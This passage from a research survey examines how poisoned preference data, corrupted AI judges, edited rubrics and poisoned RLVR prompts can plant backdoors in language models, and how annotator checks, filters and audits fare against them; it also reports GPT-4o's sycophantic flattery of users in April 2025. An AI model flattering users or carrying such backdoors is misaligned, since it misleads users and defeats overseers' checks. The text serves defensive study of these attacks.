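The evidence doesn't show whether LoRA protects against selected flips without a trigger, such as the ones Wang and colleagues used to make answers longer. Those flips all push the model in one direction, so an adapter doesn't need to memorise them as separate exceptions. A preference for longer answers might suit a low-rank update particularly well, in which case LoRA could learn it as readily as full training does.

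## Production safeguards that research setups leave out

In most poisoning experiments, the false labels go straight into training. Rando and Tramèr explicitly assume no quality checks, and say this matches the pipeline Anthropic described in 2022. They also point out that a developer can't find the poison by searching for harmful prompts, because safety data is supposed to contain them.

Other developers have described checks that might have stopped such an attack or made it harder. Few of these checks have been tested against poisoned preferences, so their value must mostly be inferred from how each attack works.

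### Checks on annotators

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper describes a screening test for labellers. Such a test removes careless workers, but an attacker can pass it by answering honestly and then start flipping labels.

A developer can also hide test questions with known answers among the annotators' ordinary work. If honest annotators give the expected answer 75% of the time, they average 15 correct answers over 20 test questions. Someone who flips every label averages 5, which the developer would soon notice. Someone who flips only a tenth of their labels averages 14, which is too close to 15 to detect. An attacker who flips labels only on prompts with a trigger scores the same as an honest annotator, because the test questions don't contain the trigger.

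Collecting several labels per pair, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) does, is a stronger check. If honest annotators always agree, attackers need a majority to get a false label accepted. When 5% of annotators are attackers and three annotators are randomly assigned to each pair, attackers have a majority on only 0.7% of pairs. The protection is weaker when honest annotators make mistakes. If each honest annotator picks the wrong reply a quarter of the time, a pair with one attacker among its three annotators gets the false label 44% of the time. On clearer pairs, where honest annotators err 5% of the time, this falls to 10%.

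In a footnote, Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the replies. They note that Anthropic didn't explore this because a single annotator per prompt gave good results. Splitting the roles would badly weaken the "SUDO" attack. If attackers make up 5% of both groups and the pairing is random, honest people rank the replies to 95% of the prompts containing the trigger, so the trigger appears mostly with correct labels. Only 0.25% of all pairs have an attacker in both roles.

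Separating the roles does not stop an attacker who doesn't need to write prompts. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is an annotator who can change only the label. This annotator could still favor longer answers or use a natural trigger, such as questions that begin with "How". The paper also describes a way to produce a given false reward function with fewer flipped labels, which would leave fewer for a quality check to find.

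All these checks happen during labelling, so someone who edits a finished public dataset before a developer downloads it avoids them.

### Checks inside the reward

Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so a false helpfulness label can't directly change the safety score. If an annotator marks instructions for picking a padlock as the more helpful answer, perhaps correctly, the safety model can still give them a low score. But the "SUDO" attack poisons the safety comparisons. When a prompt contains the trigger, the safety model would score the harmful reply higher, and the helpfulness model might well do the same.

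A rule-based reward scores replies against written criteria, such as whether a reply explains how to commit a crime. If the component that applies the rule never trained on the poisoned comparisons, the trigger has no special effect on it. The amount of protection depends on the rule's weight. In the earlier padlock example, a poisoned reward gap of 0.5 with $\beta = 0.1$ raised the probability of the harmful reply from 2% to 75% at the optimum. A rule that subtracts 0.3 from harmful replies would lower that to 13%, and one that subtracts 1 would lower it to about 0.01%. Such rules would not stop an attacker who promotes Coca-Cola unless one of them covered brands.

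A developer can also train an ensemble of reward models and use their average, median or lowest score. This helps little if every model is trained on the same poisoned pairs, since all the reward models that Rando and Tramèr poisoned lost accuracy when the trigger was present. The models therefore need data from different annotators. Suppose a developer splits the 42,537 harmlessness pairs among five reward models, and one attacker's 212 false labels all go to the same model. The poison rate in that model's data rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, but one corrupted score has little effect on the median of five. If the attackers are spread across all five groups, the ensemble does not give this protection. Baumgärtner and colleagues' clean reward model shows the value of independent data, since it rarely favored responses with planted mentions until those mentions became common.

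*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest recent description of a production reward. OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with reward signals from several sources, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. The post doesn't explain how each signal is produced or weighted, so outsiders can't tell how strong a poisoned preference in one signal would have to be to outweigh the others.

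### Evaluation before release

The same account, dated 2 May 2025, lists the checks an update to ChatGPT had to go through. OpenAI tested skills such as maths and coding offline, asked experts to talk to the model, and ran safety evaluations. It then ran an A/B test, which compared the new model with the old one on a small number of users. For frontier models it also used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures.

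These checks could catch an attack that changes ordinary replies if someone measures or notices the change. An expert tester would catch a model that praises Pfizer when asked about wrinkles, but might miss one that writes answers a third longer, and users in an A/B test might even prefer the longer answers.

A backdoor is much harder to catch, because the poisoned models in the "SUDO" experiment scored about as well as clean ones when prompts lacked the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt per million, an A/B test with 100,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including it at least once, and one odd reply wouldn't noticeably change the averages. Red teamers would have to guess the trigger string to find the backdoor.

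### Filters tested on poisoned pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested whether existing methods for finding anomalous training data could find the poison in a DPO dataset. They poisoned 5% of the pairs with a trigger and tried four filters, most of which came from work on image classifiers:

- **Spectral filtering.** In image models, poisoned examples often stand out along one direction in the network's internal representation. In Mistral 7B's last two layers they didn't, so removing the 10% most extreme pairs missed most of the poison.
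- **Gradient clustering.** Poisoned examples may push the weights in unusual directions and so form clusters of their own. With Llama 2 7B, the clusters that consisted mainly of poison held only one to five pairs each.
- **Removing high-loss pairs.** A false label should be hard to fit because it contradicts the rest of the data. Dropping the 10% of pairs with the highest loss also missed most of the poison.
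- **Removing low-loss pairs.** Dropping the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the pairs selected by DPO score. It did poorly against random poison and against pairs selected by gradient direction.

The high-loss filter probably failed because of the trigger. A false label on an ordinary prompt contradicts similar pairs, but a model can fit false labels on triggered prompts by learning a separate rule for them. Once the model has learned that rule well, the poisoned pairs have a low loss.

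Catching 60% of the poison would probably still not have been enough. The remaining poison equals 2% of the original dataset, or 2.2% of the pairs left after filtering. In the main experiments on Mistral, 1% of selected poison was enough to plant a clear backdoor. The poisoned pairs that the filter misses may be less effective than average, but Pathmanathan and colleagues report only how much poison the filter caught, not how a model trained on the remaining data behaved. The filter also removes about 7% of the clean pairs.

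Yang and colleagues retrained simple log-linear policies after filtering the data. They flipped 30% of 160,000 SHP pairs, removed the 48,000 pairs whose labels could affect training the most, and measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker had flipped exactly those 48,000 pairs, removing them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018.

The filter helped little against an attacker who instead chose flips to reach a particular target policy. A penalty for moving away from the reference model gave a distance of 0.130, and adding the filter reduced it to 0.118. The developer also has to set an upper limit on the number of false labels. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the filter removes more clean data than necessary. Yang and colleagues found that the defence could do more damage than the attack when the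 poison rate was small. This is a serious drawback because a real attacker is far more likely to control 1% of the data than 30%.

### Looking inside the reward model

Newer audits examine a reward model's internal activity instead of the training pairs. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts this activity into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry in the list, called a feature, is more likely than one of the original numbers to correspond to a single recognisable idea, such as refusing a dangerous request.

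In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs. They identified 32 safety-related features with help from GPT-4o and scored each pair by how much more strongly the chosen reply showed safe features than the rejected one did. To simulate an attack without a trigger, they swapped the chosen and rejected replies in the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the models. The table shows the 1B model's accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

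| How the flips were chosen | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| By reward gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |

The clean model scored 92.3 for safety and 89.4 for chat. A developer who tested only chat would notice the 5% attack based on reward gaps but miss the one based on safety features. An ordinary safety test would expose both, because neither attack depends on a trigger. Shi and colleagues didn't train a policy, so the drop may not carry over to generated text.

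They also used the scores to clean data. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the 1B model's safety accuracy to 94.2. But they did this with the original dataset, not a poisoned one, so the result doesn't show that the method stops an attack.

The missing test is worth running because swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its score, which is the chosen reply's value minus the rejected reply's value. Shi and colleagues flipped the pairs with the highest scores, so with the same features those pairs would now have the lowest scores and the filter would remove them first. The filter might also catch flipped pairs with a trigger, as long as the features came from a clean reward model. A reward model trained on the poisoned data might have learned to treat harmful replies after the trigger as safe.

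*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a direct test on the 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr released with 10% poison. A small classifier trained to distinguish pairs with "SUDO" from the same pairs without it was right 92.7% of the time on the harmlessness data when it used sparse features, compared with 54.3% when it used the model's raw internal numbers. Suppressing the features most activated by the trigger restored the correct preference in 95.1% of the pairs the trigger had reversed and kept 95.6% of the correct preferences on ordinary pairs.

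However, the researchers used examples containing the trigger both to train the classifier and to choose which features to suppress. A developer who already knew the trigger could search the dataset for it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also reports an advantage for sparse features on unseen variants of its manipulations, but a variant of a known manipulation is easier to find than a trigger nobody suspects.

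False alarms would be another problem. If the classifier errs equally often on poisoned and clean pairs, and 0.5% of the harmlessness pairs contain the trigger, it would flag about 197 of the 212 poisoned pairs along with roughly 3,100 clean ones. A developer could discard every flagged pair and still keep most of the data, but a flag would not prove an attack. The researchers leave using these features during reinforcement learning to future work, so it isn't known whether the correction would keep a policy safe.

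Auditing the finished policy takes even more resources. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that human auditors can uncover hidden objectives with tools such as autoencoders, but that training the autoencoders takes extreme amounts of computing power. The survey describes automating these audits for frontier models as an unsolved problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

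One well-documented case, though not an attack, shows how a preference in feedback data can get past production checks. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

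*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, published on 29 April, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies.

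Offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add such a test and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

The A/B test partly measured what the model had been trained to achieve, because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal. A model trained to earn approval will tend to look better on a measure of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. The same would apply to a model trained on poisoned feedback, so a developer needs at least one evaluation that doesn't depend on the source of feedback it is checking.

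The episode is good evidence that a preference in feedback can survive large-scale training with several competing rewards and pass several layers of review. It fits the small experiments, where the traits that a policy already showed often, such as long answers, were the easiest to strengthen. Chatbots often agree with their users, so reinforcement learning had plenty of agreeable replies to reward.

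The OpenAI case reveals little about how much poison an attacker would need. The preference came from large numbers of ordinary users, and OpenAI doesn't say how many ratings it used or how heavily it weighted them. OpenAI also changed several things at once, published no test of the ratings alone, and described its explanation as an early assessment.

The episode also cannot show whether a rare trigger would survive, because it involved no trigger. OpenAI caught the problem within days because the behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations. Users would not have seen or reported a backdoor that only its author knew how to activate.

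### Do laboratory attacks look too easy?

Experiments without safeguards probably exaggerate the danger of some attacks. An annotator who writes "SUDO" prompts and also ranks the replies would find it much harder to poison the data if the developer separated the two jobs or collected five labels per pair. Developers also have good reason to keep their fraud checks secret, so real pipelines may be better protected than published ones.

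The opposing view is that nobody can count a safeguard as evidence without knowing what it does. There are few public descriptions of annotator checks, and most are old. Anthropic's 2022 description matches the assumptions in the "SUDO" experiment. Developers may also have opened new routes for attackers since then. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr warned that curation would become harder if companies automatically trained on feedback from millions of untrusted users. By 2025, OpenAI was using such feedback as a reward, according to its own accounts, which don't describe how it screened the ratings.

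Both views are compatible with the experiments, because the published thresholds refer to poison that reaches training. If an attack needs a share $t$ of the data and the checks remove a share $c$ of the false labels, the attacker has to submit roughly $t/(1-c)$. For an attack that needs 0.5%, that would be about 1.25% if the checks caught 60% of the false labels, and 5% if they caught 90%. Only the developer can measure $c$, by planting false labels in its own pipeline and counting how many get through. It would have to test each kind of attack separately, since a check that stops nearly all dishonest annotators may not catch any changes made to a public dataset after labelling.

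## AI feedback and verifiable rewards in place of human comparisons

Annotator checks protect a model only insofar as developers still train it on annotators' labels. Much post-training now uses feedback from other language models or from programs that check answers. An attacker who flips human comparisons may therefore influence a smaller part of training than in the experiments. But attackers have new targets, including the training prompts, the model that gives the scores and that model's instructions.

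### What has replaced the human comparison

A model judge is a language model that scores a reply or picks the better of two. For the shed prompt, it might give the padlock instructions 2 out of 10. A rubric breaks this judgement into written criteria, such as whether the reply explains how to force a lock. The judge checks the reply against each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the policy's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. No program can check advice about a neighbour's shed this way, so developers mostly use RLVR for subjects such as maths and coding.

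Public sources show that AI feedback and verifiable rewards are replacing human comparisons, but not by how much. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, write that GRPO and model judges now account for much of post-training, but they don't give shares. No leading developer appears to have published how it divides post-training between human comparisons, judges, rubrics and checked answers. Meta's description of six rounds of human comparisons for Llama 3 dates from July 2024. In its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still influenced the model directly, but didn't say whether people, models or programs produced the other reward signals.

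A mixture of this kind is likely to persist, because a program that checks correctness does not assess other qualities. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length, and cites 2026 work from Microsoft and Xiaomi. False labels in a public dataset of human comparisons could also affect a pipeline that employs no annotators, if its judge model was trained on that dataset.

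### The case that poisoned comparisons matter less

When a program checks the answer, as it can for maths problems, a dishonest annotator has no preference label to flip and can't make a wrong answer score higher. The poison rates at which flipped labels corrupted PPO or DPO therefore don't apply to this kind of training.

Human comparisons may also be relatively hard to poison. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo and colleagues planted jailbreak backdoors through SFT, RLHF and RLVR, and found it hardest through RLHF. For RLHF, they followed Rando and Tramèr's recipe with 5% poison, which is about the threshold Rando and Tramèr found. They flipped random pairs for RLHF but carefully selected the prompts for their own RLVR attack, so the comparison has the same flaw as the published one between DPO and PPO.

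The full title of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes post-training as "Robust to Erroneous Rewards". Tolerance of scattered errors would help a developer whose checker sometimes fails, but it would help much less if the errors all rewarded the same behaviour. Ordinary annotator noise is a poor guide to the effects of a trigger attack for the same reason.

This argument is convincing for maths and code, but most of the attacks in the preference studies aimed to make the model do other things, such as praise a brand, write longer answers or comply with harmful requests. These behaviours concern tone, helpfulness and safety, which usually have no answer key, so developers need people or model judges to assess them. Poisoned comparisons can reach the model through either.

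### Poisoned prompts with an honest verifier

RLVR still needs a set of prompts, which developers often download. Guo and colleagues, who presented their attack at the ACL conference in July 2026, changed only those prompts and left the verifier and its answer key correct. Each poisoned prompt ties a checkable problem to a harmful request, so that a model that refuses tends to lose the reward for the problem. Because the verifier checks only the problem's answer, it gives the full reward to a correct reply that also contains harmful text.

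The experiments trained five chat models with GRPO and added 200 poisoned prompts to each dataset. That is 2.5% of the 8,000 maths problems, 2% of the 10,000 coding problems and about 1.5% of the 13,000 science questions. The table gives the maths results. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered when the trigger was present.

| Model | Attack success before training | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Maths accuracy, clean training | Maths accuracy, poisoned training |
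|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1 | 13.5 | 74.4 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9 | 15.6 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1 | 11.2 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6 | 25.7 | 73.2 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0 | 10.7 | 75.7 | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Across all three subjects, attack success after poisoned training ranged from 60.5% to 76.3%. Poisoning hardly changed maths accuracy or the models' safety scores on prompts without the trigger, so a developer monitoring those figures would see a normal run.

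The headline rates count a request as answered if any of eight sampled replies was harmful. If every reply had the same independent chance of being harmful, a 14% chance per reply would be enough to produce a rate of 70%. Requests differ in difficulty, so the true average chance per reply is probably higher. For Qwen2.5 7B, the mean harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.35, a large increase but less dramatic than the one in the table.

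Adding the trigger to harmful requests also raised attack success before any poisoned training, from 2% to 18% on one benchmark for the original Qwen2.5 7B model. Training then raised it to 59%. The trigger is a long set of instructions rather than a short string such as "SUDO", and Guo and colleagues concede that this makes it easier to detect.

Results about flipped labels don't carry over directly, because this attack flips no labels, but the argument about sampling does. Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all eight replies to it get the same reward. If the policy earns the reward on a poisoned prompt 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain both outcomes. If it earns the reward 10% of the time, 57% of groups do. Guo and colleagues selected prompts on which other models' results varied. Without that step, attack success on one benchmark fell from 59% to 42.6%.

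The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the data, as it did in the pretraining experiments with triggers. Guo and colleagues found similar attack success at different dataset sizes when they kept the number of poisoned prompts fixed. Clean maths, science and coding problems don't directly counteract the backdoor, so adding more of them probably wouldn't dilute it.

Reinforcement learning also spread the behaviour further than SFT did. With 200 poisoned examples on Qwen2.5 3B, the SFT backdoor worked on 78.8% of familiar kinds of request but only 38.9% of harmful agent and coding tasks. The RLVR backdoor worked on 68.9% of the familiar kinds of request and 81.9% of the agent and coding tasks. This agrees with what Rando and Tramèr found for PPO.

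The reward in these experiments covered only the checkable answer, and the training had no KL penalty. A production run may also score each reply with a safety judge. Harmful text would then lower the reward, and the attack would have to succeed despite that. Guo and colleagues didn't test such a mixture.

An attacker could also corrupt the answer key or the tests, which none of these experiments did. A wrong key might do little harm. If the key lists 24 when the true answer is 23, and no reply in the group gives 24, every reply scores zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Weak tests could do more harm, because tests that don't check for a security flaw give full marks to flawed code that the policy may already write quite often.

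### One judge can affect every label

A corrupted judge can affect every pair it scores, while a false human comparison directly affects only one. Suppose a developer trains a judge on 100,000 examples, of which an attacker has altered 1,000, and then uses it to label a million new pairs. The poison rate in the judge's training data is 1%, but the corrupted judge produces all million labels, even though the attacker altered none of those pairs. The poison rate doesn't measure how many of the labels the attack changes or whether the changes all favour the same behaviour, and the harm depends on both.

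In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks of roughly this size. They fine-tuned a 7B Mistral model on 100,000 examples to grade replies from 1 to 5. Poisoning 1% of the training data with a one-token trigger tripled the score of the attacker's model. When the attacker had full control over which examples to poison, the score rose from 1.5 to 4.9. Attackers who could only place good replies containing the trigger on websites, without choosing their labels, still inflated scores by 20%.

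These results are consistent with the experiments on reward models, where 0.5% poison was enough to cause serious damage. A reward model trained on comparisons is a kind of judge, so the evidence from those experiments carries over well to AI judges. But the relevant poison rate is now that of the judge's own training data, which a developer who uses another company's model as a judge may be unable to inspect.

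It is less clear whether a policy would learn from such a judge. Tong and colleagues studied judges that evaluate finished models, and their attacker also trained the evaluated model to write the trigger in every reply. In reinforcement learning, the policy would have to write the trigger itself before the judge could reward it. It would almost never produce a rare string such as "cf" by chance, though it might produce a trigger based on writing style. A trigger in the prompt avoids this problem, and Tong and colleagues report that poisoned instructions work about as well as poisoned replies.

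Some safeguards for human labels lose their value when a single AI model does the judging. For example, a corrupted judge asked for five labels on the same pair will mostly repeat its error. Tong and colleagues found that averaging the weights of separately trained judges reduced the attack's success to almost zero without harming the judge's ordinary performance. This defence requires access to the weights, so a developer who only has API access to a judge can't use it.

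An uncompromised AI judge can also let poison through if it checks for the wrong thing. In one experiment in *Malice in Agentland*, a teacher model browsed websites that contained hidden malicious instructions, and its recorded actions became training data for a smaller model. Llama 3.1 70B labelled each record with a goal and then graded whether the actions made sense for that goal. The 1,242 poisoned records that passed made up 2.3% of the final dataset. The smaller model followed the hidden instructions 41% of the time before this training and about 92% afterwards. Like the verifier in the RLVR attack, the filter applied its criterion correctly, but that criterion did not cover the harmful behaviour.

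### Biases that leave no visible trace

In most preference attacks, an auditor who read the poisoned pairs could in principle see the brand name or harmful reply. Research on subliminal learning suggests that reading the data doesn't always reveal what a model will learn from it. In the original experiments, a teacher model with a trait, such as a preference for one animal, wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers acquired the trait. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a judge can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text.

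*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) used one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as a neutral student and another as a judge instructed to love a particular animal. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge labelled as preferred the sequence whose probability rose most when it had that instruction, and as rejected the one whose probability rose least. When that animal was the cat, DPO on these labels made the student choose cats more often in multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, and swapping the labels made it choose them less often. Results were also clear for lions but weak for pandas.

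The effect for cats was about eleven times as large under DPO as under SFT on the preferred sequences alone. The reverse held in the experiment on hostility to AI, where SFT instilled the behaviour more reliably than DPO. The two results are compatible. In the hostility experiment, the attacker's text contained the unwanted behaviour, so SFT could train the model to copy it. In the cat experiment, each sequence is harmless on its own, and the information lies mostly in the contrast between the preferred and rejected sequences, which only DPO uses.

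Kim and Choi tested the same idea with GRPO on two small student models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. The student wrote invented words or numbers, and its reward was the probability that the judge model assigned to them. Each run was paired with another whose judge favoured a different animal. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and animal pair, two failed a validity check and 17 showed clear transfer. In two combinations, they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, and the transfer disappeared.

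The effects were small. In the 17 clear cases, the relative likelihood of the two animal names differed between twin runs by about 2% to 18%. Kim and Choi sampled answers for twelve combinations. The animals that students named changed in only two of them, and neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. With judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, seven of twelve combinations showed transfer at some point in training, and in four of those seven it also affected the students' answers. In two combinations, the student ended up further from the judge's disposition than its twin did.

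Transfer also depended on a close match between judge and student. No individual combination showed clear transfer when the judge came from the other model family, and none of 16 tests with 8B judges did either. Using a judge unrelated to the policy may therefore give a developer some protection, at least against signals this faint, while having a model grade its own successor may give less.

Poison thresholds from human comparisons don't apply to feedback from a biased AI judge, because the judge produces every label and no individual label is visibly false. The distinction between independent mistakes and a shared bias still applies, because a single judge has the same bias on every prompt.

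### Changing the rubric

An attacker can influence many labels with a few words in a rubric. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) studies rubric edits that preserve a judge's benchmark performance but shift its preferences on other prompts. In its experiments, DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the rubric, Qwen3-14B applies it to pairs from datasets including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and policies then train on the resulting labels. A developer who tested the edited rubric only on the benchmark would have no reason to reject it.

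The false labels from such a rubric form ordinary preference pairs, so experiments on flipped labels should help predict their effect on training. Experiments that flip selected pairs are probably a better guide than those that flip pairs at random, because a rubric changes labels systematically. For example, a rubric edited to give extra credit for detailed instructions would tend to reverse pairs in which a detailed harmful reply had lost to a short refusal. These reversals would be more like the length attack by Wang and colleagues than like random mistakes.

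Rubrics are also much easier to inspect than preference data, because a person can read a page of criteria in minutes but can't read 100,000 pairs. Inspection protects against poisoning only to the extent that the reader can foresee how a judge will apply each sentence, and a developer who generates a separate rubric for every prompt loses most of that protection.

### Poison that was there before reinforcement learning

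Later training on clean rewards may not remove a backdoor from an earlier stage. In *Malice in Agentland*, a backdoor that made a 7B model leak users' details survived one epoch of GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks. The researchers also ran a second and a third epoch on the same tasks.

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) includes a related test with DPO. The attack hides a planted behaviour, such as recommending a fictional textbook, in the written reasoning of SFT examples. The questions and final answers stay correct, so a program that checked the answers would accept every poisoned example. In the main experiment, 10 poisoned examples out of 1,000 made a 14B model recommend the book in 79% of relevant replies. The DPO test used a 3B model and 10,000 clean pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning.

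| Measure | Before | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: attack success | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| GRPO: tasks completed | 35.4% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 45.3% |
| DPO: attack success | 60% | 56% | 51% | – |
| DPO: score on MATH-500 | 63.8% | 61.8% | 51.2% | – |

The extra epochs of GRPO left the backdoor intact. DPO reduced the planted behaviour from 60% to 51% of the relevant replies. The model also lost 12.6 points on a standard maths test, so the behaviour may have faded as part of a general decline. With only 100 test questions, the drop could also be partly chance.

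In both tests, the models had already learned the behaviour and the later data contained no poison, so neither shows how well clean data dilutes poisoned labels. A dilution experiment mixes false and honest labels in the same stage of training and tests whether the model learns the false preference at all. The GRPO result therefore doesn't contradict Rando and Tramèr's finding that PPO failed to learn a backdoor from 4% poison.

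The clean PPO and DPO runs by Sanderson and colleagues are the more relevant comparison. They penalised the behaviour that the backdoor produced and almost eliminated it. Training a model to reason better about mathematics, by contrast, has little to do with whether it recommends a textbook. The choice of algorithm may matter less than whether the clean feedback penalises the behaviour the attacker planted. A pipeline that moves from human safety comparisons to checked answers could therefore become harder to poison through new labels but worse at removing existing poison.
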